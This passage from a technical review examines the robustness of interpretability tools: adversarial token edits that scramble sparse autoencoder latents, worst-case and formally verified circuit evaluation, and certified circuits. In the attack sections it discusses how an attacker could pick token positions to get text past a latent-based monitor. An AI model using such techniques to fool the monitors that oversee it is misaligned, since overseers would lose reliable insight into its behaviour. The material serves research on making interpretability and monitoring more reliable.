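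For both Gemma models, the SAE with more latents kept slightly less of the original set (70.9% against 73.4% for Gemma2-2B, and 68.7% against 71.5% for Gemma2-9B). Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) report a related result for images in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They altered attributes that people had labelled, so they knew which concepts ought to change. Adding more latents relative to the size of the activation vector could make the SAE's response match the expected change less well.

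The synonym test also provides a baseline for the targeted attacks. Li and colleagues report that the highest overlap an attack achieved with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap left after replacing a word with a synonym. If the synonym leaves an overlap of 70%, the attack reaches about 55%. In the SAE's representation, the attacked text is then almost as similar to an unrelated text as two near-identical sentences are to each other.

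The comparison does not show how much the search contributes. The synonym figure is an average over 50 versions, while each attack keeps the best of many candidates. Synonyms also fit the sentence, whereas the attack's tokens often do not. Replacing a token with a random one would help to separate these effects, much as Ghorbani and colleagues compared their attacks on saliency maps with random noise. If random code names also cut the overlap to around 30%, the SAE would be sensitive to odd tokens in general, and the search would add little.

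### Did the model's activations change?

An edit might change the latents because the SAE is fragile or because the model's own activations have changed. To tell these causes apart, Li and colleagues used their linear probes, which detect one concept per dataset in the activations. Every probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts, and the researchers then ran each one on 600 attacked texts.

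The probes missed the concept slightly more often after the attack. The largest increase was 4.5 percentage points, for positive sentiment in Gemma2-2B. The increase was at most 1.5 points for Gemma2-9B, and zero on three of the four datasets for Llama3-8B. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not substantially change the model's internal representations.

The probes do not support such a broad conclusion. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Suppose an activation vector has two entries, and the probe outputs "business" whenever the first is above 1. An attack that changes the vector from (3, 0) to (3, 4) leaves the probe's score at 3 but moves the vector by 4, which is more than its original length. If an SAE has a "software" latent that responds to the second entry, that latent should switch on.

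A probe can also miss changes in the direction it does measure. If the first entry falls from 3 to 1.1, the probe still outputs "business". Gemma2-9B's activation vectors have 3,584 dimensions, and a single probe measures only one direction in that space.

The 600 texts may also make the attacks look milder, because Li and colleagues drew them from the full collection of attacked texts, which seems to include attacks on single latents and attacks that had little effect. The relevant texts here are those whose latents changed most.

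The earlier version of the paper used a different control, based on the model's summaries of the text. Each prompt ends with "The previous sentence is about", so the model continues with a summary. GPT-4.1-mini compared the summaries before and after successful attacks, and found no notable difference for 94% to 100% of the attacks that changed one token. This is reasonable evidence that the model's behaviour stayed the same, at least for summaries. It is weaker evidence about activations, since a model can leave an odd token out of its summary and still represent it internally.

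Li and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that the attacks work without notably affecting the model's outputs. The published abstract makes a stronger claim, replacing "outputs" with "activations". But in an appendix to the same version, they suggest that untargeted attacks work better in deeper layers because small edits can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. If so, part of the effect comes from the model.

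### A test that would separate the SAE from the model

An SAE's latents depend only on the activation vector, so they cannot change unless the activations do. What matters is how large a change in the activations is needed. Before $\phi$, the encoder value of latent $i$ is $w_i \cdot h + b_i$, where $w_i$ is the latent's row of the encoder matrix. If the activations change from $h$ to $h'$, this value changes by at most

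$$|w_i \cdot h' - w_i \cdot h| \leq \|w_i\| \, \|h' - h\|.$$

Suppose $w_i$ has length 1 and a JumpReLU latent is 6 above its threshold. An attack must move the activations by at least 6 to switch it off. If the activation vector has length 100, a 6% change might be enough, and the SAE would look fragile. If the vector has length 10, the activations must change by at least 60%, and the model would look like the main cause.

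The simplest test would therefore compare how much the latents changed with how much the activations changed. The relative representation stability metric of Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues already does this for attributions. The ratio of the two changes has no natural scale, so the test would also need to measure it for ordinary edits that change the activations by the same amount.

A stronger test would build the limit into the attack:

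$$\max_{x'} \; d_z(z, z') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_x(x, x') \leq 1 \;\text{ and }\; \|h' - h\| \leq \eta\|h\|.$$

The last condition is the side constraint missing from the original formulation, applied to activations instead of outputs. If attacks still replaced most of the latents at $\eta = 0.05$, the SAE would clearly be at fault. If they stopped working, most of the measured fragility would come from the model.

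In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) changed the model instead of the input, fine-tuning Gemma 3 1B on several tasks and comparing its activations and SAE latents before and after. The SAE stayed the same throughout. After training on a logical reasoning task, the cosine similarity in a late layer was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 for the latents.

Cosine similarity exaggerates how much more the latents changed than the activations. For two vectors of equal length, the activations' similarity of 0.960 corresponds to a change of about 28% of that length, and the latents' similarity of 0.557 to a change of about 94%. On this rough calculation, the latents changed a little over three times as much as the activations.

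Raw cosine similarity can also hide changes when all activation vectors share a large constant part. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions after a shared offset of (10, 0) is subtracted. The encoder in Chopra's SAEs subtracts such an offset, so part of the difference between 0.960 and 0.557 may come from removing a constant that carried no information about the text. A separating test should subtract the average activation before computing the similarity.

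Bolik and colleagues found indirect evidence that SAE latents largely reflect the model. When they ranked words by how similar each was to its category, the ranking based on shared latents was closer to the ranking based on activations than to people's judgements. The two model-based rankings were not identical, so the SAE may add some errors.

Another approach is to pass the SAE's reconstruction to the next layer in place of the real activations and see what the model does. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tried this with attacks that made a CLIP image model misclassify pictures. The model still largely misclassified them when it ran on the reconstructions, although the SAE may have filtered out some of the adversarial change. In that case, the latents changed because the attack had fooled the model itself.

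The same experiment would also be useful for the headlines. Suppose the model's summary of "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views" is still about a company's profit. If the summary became about software when the model ran on the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE would have lost information the model was using. If the summary stayed about profit, the latents would still contain the information the model needed, and the problem would be reading too much into which latents are active.

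### The average attack and the worst attack

The published figures average over token positions, but someone trying to get a text past a monitor needs only one position that works.

For single latents, the gap could be large. An average success rate of 60% might mean that 60% of the latents can be switched from every position and the rest from none, or that every latent can be switched from 60% of the positions. In the second case, an attacker who chose the position would succeed every time. Reporting the result at the best position for each text, alongside the average, would show which case is closer to the truth.

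A larger budget can also make attacks much stronger. In the earlier version, appending up to three tokens to sentences from the Art & Science dataset raised the overlap with the target by 75% for Llama3-8B and 69% for Gemma2-9B, while replacing one token raised it by 29% and 32%. These must be proportional increases, because the overlap started at 31.3% on average and adding the three-token increases as percentage points would take the average above 100%. The gains from replacing one token are well below the near-doubling in the later version. That version selected its pairs differently, so the near-doubling may depend a good deal on the choice of texts.

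### Depth, transfer and computing power

Li and colleagues report most results for one later layer of each model, such as layer 30 of 42 in Gemma2-9B. They also attacked other layers of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. Targeted attacks on deeper layers reached a lower overlap with the unrelated text, but the overlap before the attack was also lower. Untargeted attacks became more effective with depth.

Their explanation is that deeper layers represent a text more abstractly and in a more distributed way, which makes it harder to produce a particular set of latents with one token but easier to disrupt the existing set. They attribute the targeted trend to the model's layers rather than to the SAEs. This is plausible, but it means that a difference in scores between two layers is weak evidence of which SAE is better.

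Attacks designed for one model had a weaker effect on another. In the earlier experiments, the effect fell by up to 25.3 percentage points for targeted attacks and 43.8 for untargeted ones. The transferred texts still changed the second model's latents, which could mean that the models share a weakness or that any strange token disrupts an SAE. The missing comparison with random tokens would also help distinguish between these explanations.

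Limited computing power kept the searches small. At each position, the targeted attack on the whole set of latents ran for 30 rounds of 200 candidates, so it tried at most 6,000 different tokens, or 6% of a vocabulary of 100,000. The untargeted attack tried at most 2,000. Gradients guide the choice of candidates, so the search is much better than a random sample of that size, but it may still miss the worst token. One longer attack of 50 rounds took about 10 minutes.

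### Later studies and the case for using SAEs

Li and colleagues ask readers not to treat their results as a verdict against SAEs. They suggest that researchers look for ways to remove noise from the latents, and that the attacks could help identify unreliable latents. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that SAEs may be ill-suited to monitoring models, and in the second they added the qualification "without further denoising or postprocessing".

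Neither version attacks a working monitor based on latents. The probes read the model's activations, and the overlap ratio weights all the top latents equally, whereas a monitor's output might depend on a few hundred latents and barely change when others do.

*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* provides some evidence on this from ordinary changes to prompts. It trained linear classifiers on SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful prompts. Adding irrelevant context, changing the format or making small edits changed 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of change. The classifiers were therefore much steadier than a 30% loss of latents after a synonym substitution might suggest. Restoring about 20 latents per prompt to their original values reversed roughly 72% of the resulting errors. But an attacker would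 concentrate on those latents, and the study did not search for the worst prompt.

The same study compared kinds of prompt changes across 27 SAEs and eight language models, using 1,000 prompts. It looked for latents that moved in a consistent direction across several variants of a prompt. In all 27 SAEs, adding context or a format wrapper changed the latents more than editing punctuation or words did. An attack limited to one token therefore leaves out the ordinary changes that disturb latents most, even though many of them keep the underlying request the same.

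These results add evidence of fragility in more models and under everyday changes, but they do not replicate the attacks. Li and colleagues expect the same weakness in two related methods: transcoders, which learn to reproduce the output of part of a model from its input, and crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for several layers or models at once. The prediction is reasonable because neither is usually trained to keep its latents steady when the input changes, but they left the experiments to future work.

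## Circuits: from searching for bad inputs to proving there are none

A circuit is easier to check than a set of SAE latents, because it is supposed to still produce the model's output when researchers patch the rest of the model.

They can set the other components to zero, to their average values, or to the values they take on a different, "corrupted" input. This last method is called resample ablation. For the sentence about John and Mary, the replacement values might come from a sentence about three other people.

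### Good averages and bad inputs

Researchers usually report how well a circuit matches the model on average. Suppose the gap between their outputs is 0.1 on 990 prompts and 10 on the other ten prompts. The average is about 0.2, which looks fine, but the circuit fails badly on 1% of prompts. If those ten have something in common, the circuit is probably missing part of the mechanism.

The worst-case version of the test looks for the largest gap:

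$$\max_{x,\,\tilde{x}} \; D_{KL}\big(M(x) \,\|\, C(x, \tilde{x})\big), \qquad D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

Here $M(x)$ gives the model's probability for each possible next token, and $C(x, \tilde{x})$ gives the circuit's probabilities when the other components take their values from the corrupted input $\tilde{x}$. The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two match. If the model assigns 100% probability to one token, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit assigns that token 55%, and a divergence of 8.8 means it assigns 0.015%.

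In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured this gap for three published circuits. Two are in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect-object circuit, and the other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a number above 41. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts from a template and tested all one million pairs.

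| Task | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages in this table are already poor, partly because any clean prompt could be paired with any corrupted one. The original tests of the indirect-object circuit changed the names but kept the place and object. With that pairing, the circuit's mean falls to 0.59, but the worst pair scores about 8.8, which is 15.47 standard deviations higher, so here the average does hide bad inputs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the looser pairing by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit gives no role to the place or object, so changing them should not matter.

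They note that the worst indirect-object prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the ten worst pairs contain only six different clean sentences, and three of those are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, a man gives something to a woman in the clean sentence, and the corrupted sentence has only men's names. Components outside the circuit may therefore carry information about the recipient's gender. Swapping the names would test this.

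The size of the divergences is harder to interpret, because the published scores and outputs are hard to reconcile. In two of the ten worst indirect-object pairs, the circuit's most likely next word is the correct name, yet the divergence is above 13. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the circuit must give its most likely token a probability of at least 1 in 50,000. That token could add at most about 10.8 to the divergence, and the full model gives very little probability to any other token. The scores may still rank the pairs usefully, but their absolute values need caution.

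For the Python task, seven of the ten worst pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit tends to predict "file" even though the clean function has no such parameter. The greater-than circuit did best. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

The largest gap in a sample is only a lower bound on the largest possible gap, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead derive how many samples are needed to bound a percentile. With 1,049 independent pairs, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This doesn't limit how large the gap can be in the remaining 1% of cases, and a failure on one prompt in 10 million would probably not appear in the sample. They also drew prompts at random, so a search that edits tokens to increase the gap, like the attacks on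 SAEs, might find larger gaps.

### Verifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Hadad and colleagues rule out bad inputs with the same kind of verifier that other researchers use to prove that a set of features is sufficient. They work with image classifiers, where a small region around an input is easy to define. For an image with correct label $y$, they require

$$|f_G(z)_y - f_C(z)_y| \leq \delta \quad \text{for every } z \text{ in the region.}$$

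$f_G(z)_y$ and $f_C(z)_y$ are the full model's and the circuit's logits (scores before conversion to probabilities) for the correct label. The tolerance is $\delta$. The region contains every image that differs from one of three chosen images by at most $\epsilon$ at each pixel.

Verifiers normally check a single network, but this condition involves two. Hadad and colleagues therefore make a copy of the circuit, with the missing components set to zero, and join it to the full model so that both receive the same input. The combined network outputs both sets of logits. The verifier then searches the region for an input on which the two logits for the correct label differ by more than $\delta$.

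For example, suppose the full model computes $2x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and the proposed circuit keeps only $2x$. At $x = 0.9$ the two outputs are identical, so the circuit passes a test at that point. If the region runs from 0.4 to 1.4 and the tolerance is 0.3, the verifier can return $x = 1.4$, where the outputs differ by 0.4.

To find a circuit, the method starts with the whole model and goes through its components one by one, from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier proves that the rest still meets the condition, and keeps it otherwise. VeriX finds sufficient sets of features in much the same way, and for features, one pass guarantees that no more can be removed.

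Circuits do not always allow this shortcut, because components can cancel each other out. For example, a model might compute $v_1 - v_2 + v_3$, where all three components equal $x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, so its output is $x$. Removing $v_1$ or $v_3$ gives 0 and removing $v_2$ gives $2x$, so the search keeps all three. But removing both $v_1$ and $v_2$ leaves $v_3$, which gives the right output on its own.

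Hadad and colleagues prove that one pass is enough if the circuit also has to tolerate a range of replacement values, and if any mixture of component values from different inputs could also arise from a single input. The example doesn't meet the second condition, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always equal, so no input gives $v_1 = 1$ and $v_2 = 0$. Components of real networks also depend on each other, so few networks are likely to meet the condition exactly.

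### Sampled and proven circuits

They compared this method with a version that checks the tolerance only on the three chosen images. The datasets were CIFAR-10 photographs, MNIST digits, GTSRB traffic signs and TaxiNet, a set of runway images for steering aircraft. The components were neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other three datasets.

| Dataset (components in the model) | Sampled: time | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Proven: time | Proven: size | Proven: robust |
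|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (72) | 0.23 s | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 s | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST (31) | 0.31 s | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 s | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB (48) | 0.11 s | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 s | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet (8) | 0.01 s | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 s | 6.8 | 100% |

The robustness figures are the share of circuits that passed the verifier, not the share of inputs on which a circuit works. The proven circuits all pass because the search removes a component only after the verifier has approved the circuit without it. The circuit sizes are more informative, since they show that the guarantee typically required only one to three extra components. But these models are tiny. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34, not the paper's figure of 31.

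The sampled method is a weak baseline because it never tests a perturbed image. It also removes components until little of the tolerance is left. With a tolerance of 2, it accepts a circuit whose gap is 1.99 on the original images, and a slight perturbation could push the gap to 2.01. The circuit would then count as a failure, although it is hardly worse than one that passes. A fairer comparison would also run the sampled method with a stricter tolerance, or attack each candidate circuit with gradient-based perturbations.

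Hadad and colleagues overstate the fragility of the sampled circuits when they say that even infinitesimal perturbations break them. The outputs of these networks change continuously, so if a circuit's gap is below the tolerance at an image, the gap stays below it in some small region around that image. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, 73.7% of the sampled circuits passed when each pixel could change by 0.007, and 46.5% passed at 0.015.

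Larger regions make the proven circuits less useful as explanations. When the pixel limit for MNIST rose from 0.01 to 0.05, the average proven circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which is most of the network. None of the sampled circuits passed at the 0.05 limit.

The tolerance also limits what the proof guarantees. It was 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB, and it applies only to the correct label's logit. The proof doesn't constrain the circuit's logits for other labels, so a proven circuit may still give a different answer from the model. In a separate test on MNIST, the circuit had to keep the correct label ahead of the model's runner-up by at least half the original margin. This is closer to requiring the same answer, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

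A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and covers all the replacement values that inputs in a region could produce for the components outside the circuit. This addresses the problem with the Python circuit, whose output depended heavily on the corrupted input. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or average replacement values passed this test. On CIFAR-10, however, the proven circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they did little to simplify the model.

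### Replacing exact proofs with votes

Randomised smoothing, used for the 2025 pixel-level certificates for saliency maps, avoids slow verifier queries. Its guarantee comes from random changes to the input, so it works for a network of any size.

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, had already applied it to saliency maps. They wanted to guarantee that at least $i$ of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels stay in the top $K$ when an image changes by a Euclidean distance of at most $\rho$. If $h_{[i]}$ is the $i$-th highest score in a map averaged over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and all scores lie between 0 and 1, the condition is

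$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(h_{[i]}) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \geq h_{[2K-i]}.$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The left-hand side allows for the higher score falling and the lower one rising as the image changes. With $K = 100$, guaranteeing 80 pixels means comparing the 80th score with the 120th. If the 80th is 0.70, $\rho$ is 0.03 and $\sigma$ is 0.3, the guarantee requires the 120th to be at most about 0.63.

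Ordinary SmoothGrad gave guarantees that were too weak to use. With the usual 50 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, sampling error alone requires a gap of at least 0.79 between the two scores. Raising the number of copies to 8,192 reduced the sampling error, but the guarantees were still poor. Levine and colleagues therefore changed the explanation by replacing the highest pixel scores in each noisy copy with 1 and the rest with 0, then averaging across copies. A pixel's final score is the share of copies in which it was among the highest.

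This version gave useful guarantees on ImageNet, but only for very small changes. In the main example, $\rho$ is 0.03 with pixel values between 0 and 1, so changing a single colour value of one pixel by 0.03 would reach the limit. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by about that much, giving a total distance roughly 400 times as large. The pixel-level certificates also use votes, but they certify each pixel separately instead of counting how many stay in the top $K$.

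### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the pixel-by-pixel approach to circuits, with model components in place of pixels. Its guarantee concerns the dataset that researchers use to find the circuit. For example, they might use 50 photographs of crocodiles to find a circuit for "crocodile", and swapping a few of the photographs can produce a different circuit.

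The method deletes each photograph with probability $p_{del}$, runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. With $p_{del} = 0.6$, each run uses about 20 of the 50 photographs. The method certifies a component as part of the circuit if the algorithm would select it in more than a fraction $\tau$ of runs (0.95 in the image experiments), and as outside the circuit if the algorithm would leave it out that often. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the final circuit.

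Suppose someone edits $r$ of the examples. In a fraction $p_{del}^r$ of runs, all of the edited examples are deleted anyway and the edits make no difference. The share of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most $1 - p_{del}^r$. A component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority if

$$\tau - (1 - p_{del}^r) \geq 0.5, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{del}} \right\rfloor.$$

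With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.6$, a share of 95% stays at or above 55% after one edit. Two edits could reduce it to 31%, so the certified radius is 1.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays unchanged for any dataset within this radius, but they prove only that certified components keep their majority. Suppose an algorithm selects a component unless the sample contains a cartoon. If the original dataset has only photographs, the component gets 100% of the votes. Adding one cartoon, which survives deletion in 40% of runs, reduces its share to 60%. The component keeps its majority but falls below the 95% threshold, so the method abstains and the component drops out of the circuit. An edit could also add a component by raising its share from just below the threshold to above it.

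Another problem is that the radius of 59 reported for one GPT-2 task must depend on how the algorithm handles empty samples. With 100 prompts and $p_{del} = 0.99$, about 37% of the samples contain no prompts. If the algorithm selected nothing in those runs, no component could get more than 63% of the votes, and none would be certified. Redrawing the empty samples would change the probabilities behind the formula. Among samples with at least one prompt, only about 29% would avoid all 59 edited prompts, too few to protect a majority.

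### Smaller circuits that disagree with the model

The experiments compared certified circuits with those found by the same algorithms without certification. In ResNet-101, an image model, the components were 3,840 channels. In GPT-2 small, they were 32,491 connections between parts of the model. The figures below are for the circuit size at which each method was most accurate.

| Test | Full model accuracy | Ordinary circuit: accuracy (share kept) | Certified circuit: accuracy (share kept) |
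|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV, objects in unusual settings | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Indirect object | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Indirect object, harder prompts with distractions | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |
| Greater-than | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |

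Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes spurious components and leaves the ones that represent the concept. The image results do not establish this, because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%. Testing the circuits on images of other classes would show how far a bias towards their own class explains their high accuracy.

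A circuit can also be highly accurate without being faithful to the model. On ImageNet-A, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 87% of the images. By the standard used in the other two studies, that would be a severe failure. A circuit that recognises crocodiles better than the model does not explain why the model gets so many of those images wrong.

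The gains also varied between models. On a vision transformer, the accuracy of the two methods differed by no more than about two percentage points. The GPT-2 results are better evidence that certified circuits are more compact, since they reached the same accuracy with many fewer connections. But the certified circuit for the indirect-object task still has about 4,200 connections (13% of the total), far more than a person could follow.

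A comparison with simple majority voting suggests that abstention improves accuracy on the tests used. Majority voting used the same 1,000 runs but kept every component that appeared in more than half of them. The certified circuits were more accurate than those from majority voting on all five image datasets. Repeating the whole procedure with 40 random seeds gave very similar circuits, with an average Jaccard index of 0.973.

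### What the proofs cover and what they cost

| Method | What can change | What the proof guarantees | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified circuits | Pixels of three images, within a small limit | The circuit's logit for the correct label stays within the tolerance | About 50 minutes per CIFAR-10 circuit |
| Certified Circuits | Up to $r$ examples in the discovery dataset | Each certified component keeps its majority | 2.4 seconds per ResNet-101 circuit, compared with 1.0 without certification |
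| Smoothed saliency maps | One image, within a small Euclidean distance | At least $i$ of the top $K$ pixels stay in the top $K$ | 8,192 noisy copies per image |

Certified Circuits takes little compute because it scores each image once and reuses the scores in all 1,000 runs. Without this shortcut, the same circuit took about 1,007 seconds. An algorithm that has to run the model again for each new set of examples could not save as much.

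A circuit can be stable under changes to the dataset and still not behave like the model on a new input. In principle, an algorithm that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would get a perfect stability certificate, just as a constant attribution has a max-sensitivity of zero. Verified circuits have a guarantee about their behaviour, but only near three images, and using three different images may produce a different circuit. The two methods could be combined, using one to stabilise the choice of components and the other to check the resulting circuit.

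Neither comes close to covering a current large language model. The CIFAR-10 search took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass through GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would take more than two weeks, and queries about a much larger network would be far harder and probably time out. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. For text, a continuous region would also include vectors that represent no word, as the regions in La Malfa and colleagues' proofs do.

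Certified Circuits runs on GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Anani and colleagues expect it to extend to larger models but have not tested this. The three tasks use short template sentences with a single correct continuation or a narrow range of them. A dataset of examples is much harder to define for behaviour such as deception or long-term planning.

For simple language tasks, exhaustive testing may be more practical than either kind of proof. The greater-than template varies only a noun and a year. The list of the ten worst pairs from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso contains several exact repeats, which suggests that there are few distinct prompts. Running the circuit on every pair would give the exact maximum for that template without a verifier, but the result would not cover sentences worded differently.

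## How robustness compares with reconstruction, sparsity and human interpretability

Researchers who propose a new SAE usually report how well it reconstructs the model's activations, how few latents it uses on each input, and how easily people or a language model can describe those latents. They rarely report how the latents respond to a changed input, although an SAE can do well on the other three measures and still be fragile.

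### The usual measures

The basic measure of reconstruction is the squared error, $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$, averaged over activation vectors from a large sample of text. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, among others, convert it to explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2},$$

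where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that returned $\bar{h}$ every time would score 0. The calculation needs no judge. A dense copy, which passes every activation through unchanged, scores 1 but explains nothing.

Some reconstruction errors matter more to the model than others. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, therefore also measure the loss recovered:

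$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{orig} - H_0}.$$

$H_{orig}$ is the model's average error in predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its error when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions, and $H_0$ is its error when zeros replace the activations. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. A dense copy of the activations again scores 100%.

The usual measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the number of nonzero latents, averaged over tokens. An all-zero code has the lowest possible $L_0$ but contains no information, so researchers compare reconstruction between SAEs with similar $L_0$. Even an SAE that does perfectly on both measures can be useless. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with an $L_0$ of 1. It would need a separate latent for every activation vector, so it would list the model's states without describing them.

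To judge interpretability, people can read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and look for a common theme. An SAE may have 100,000 latents, so a language model usually does this instead. The model writes a description of the latent from some of these texts, then uses the description to predict which of $M$ new texts activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the score as

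$$\frac{\text{number of correct predictions}}{M}.$$

Researchers average this score over a sample of latents. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which applies the test to neurons, uses 10 active and 10 inactive texts per neuron, so guessing scores 0.5. The balance matters because, if only 1% of the texts activated a latent, a judge that always answered "inactive" would score 0.99.

A dictionary with one latent for each word could get a perfect score, because the judge would only have to check whether the word was there. But that dictionary would not distinguish a river bank from a high-street bank. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* cites tests that use words with several meanings to expose failures that reconstruction and sparsity don't reveal.

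The score also depends on which texts are used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports significantly lower scores on random fragments of text than on a mixture of random and top-activating fragments. *Sparse Transformer* picks active texts in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, so weak activations are rare in the test. Huang and colleagues found that weak activations are the most likely to disappear under a paraphrase. A latent can therefore have a high interpretability score and still be unreliable near its cutoff.

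The judge also has a different task from the people in Yeh and colleagues' experiment, who had to work out which part of the input a classifier was using. A description can let the judge predict a latent perfectly without helping anyone predict the model.

### An SAE that fails only on robustness

Suppose a model's activations have two dimensions, and an SAE has two unit-length dictionary directions, 5 degrees above and 5 degrees below the horizontal axis. The SAE measures how far an activation vector extends along each direction and keeps only the latent with the larger value. For the vector (1, 0.01), the values are 0.9971 for the upper latent and 0.9953 for the lower, so the SAE keeps the upper one. For (1, −0.01), the values swap and it keeps the lower one.

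Each vector has one active latent, and the SAE reconstructs about 99.4% of the vector's squared length. Labels such as "above the axis" and "below the axis" would predict both latents perfectly. But the two vectors share no active latent, so the concept overlap ratio is 0. The latent values change from (0.997, 0) to (0, 0.997), a distance of 1.41, which is about 70 times the distance of 0.02 between the activations.

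The 99.4% figure equals the explained variance only if the average activation is zero. The two would be equal if the data also contained (−1, 0.01) and (−1, −0.01), and the SAE had two more latents pointing left. With only the original two vectors, the average is (1, 0) and the explained variance is about −59, because the error is far larger than the difference between the vectors. Measuring reconstruction can therefore reveal the problem when the data vary only slightly, but not when much larger differences make up most of the variance.

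Whether the swap is a mistake depends on what later layers use. If they use only the first coordinate, the explanation has changed for no good reason. If their output depends on whether the second coordinate is positive, the change is correct. As with the attacks on real SAEs, we cannot tell which is the case from the overlap alone.

Sparsity does not cause the problem here, because a single latent along the horizontal axis would reconstruct 99.99% of both vectors. Using both of the original latents together would also work. With suitable values, about 0.56 and 0.44, they reconstruct (1, 0.01) exactly, and swapping the values reconstructs (1, −0.01). The overlap ratio then rises to 1, but each vector needs two active latents instead of one.

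### When good reconstruction protects the latents

The example relies on two almost identical dictionary directions. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study a condition that rules this out. Take any two inputs, and let $v$ be any vector that is zero except for latents active on at least one of them. The condition is

$$(1-\delta)\|v\|^2 \;\leq\; \|W_{dec}\,v\|^2 \;\leq\; (1+\delta)\|v\|^2.$$

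When $\delta$ is small, a large change in the latents always produces a large change in the reconstruction.

They use the condition to study whether separate training runs agree, but it also limits how much the latents of one SAE can change between inputs. Suppose the SAE reconstructs $h$ and $h'$ with errors of length at most $e$. The two reconstructions can then be no more than $\|h - h'\| + 2e$ apart, and the left-hand inequality gives

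$$\|z - z'\| \;\leq\; \frac{\|h - h'\| + 2e}{\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

In the two-direction example, $e$ is 0.077 and $\delta$ is 0.985. The limit is about 1.41, almost exactly the change that occurs. With the same reconstruction error and a $\delta$ of 0.2, the limit would be 0.195. The strength of the relationship between reconstruction and robustness therefore depends on the dictionary.

For real SAEs, this limit is probably too loose to be useful. With an explained variance of 0.85, the typical error is about 39% of the typical distance between an activation vector and the average. The limit would then allow the latents to change by more than 77% of that distance, even for two nearly identical inputs. It also applies only to the size of the change, not to the number of latents that switch on or off. If many latents are close to their thresholds, a small change can switch all of them.

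### What high scores can hide

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models. SAEs with better reconstruction at a given $L_0$ did not reliably do better on other tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of detail, were slightly worse than some other types at reconstruction but much better at keeping separate concepts in separate latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) reports a similar result on artificial data, where Matryoshka SAEs scored best on quality measures but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best.

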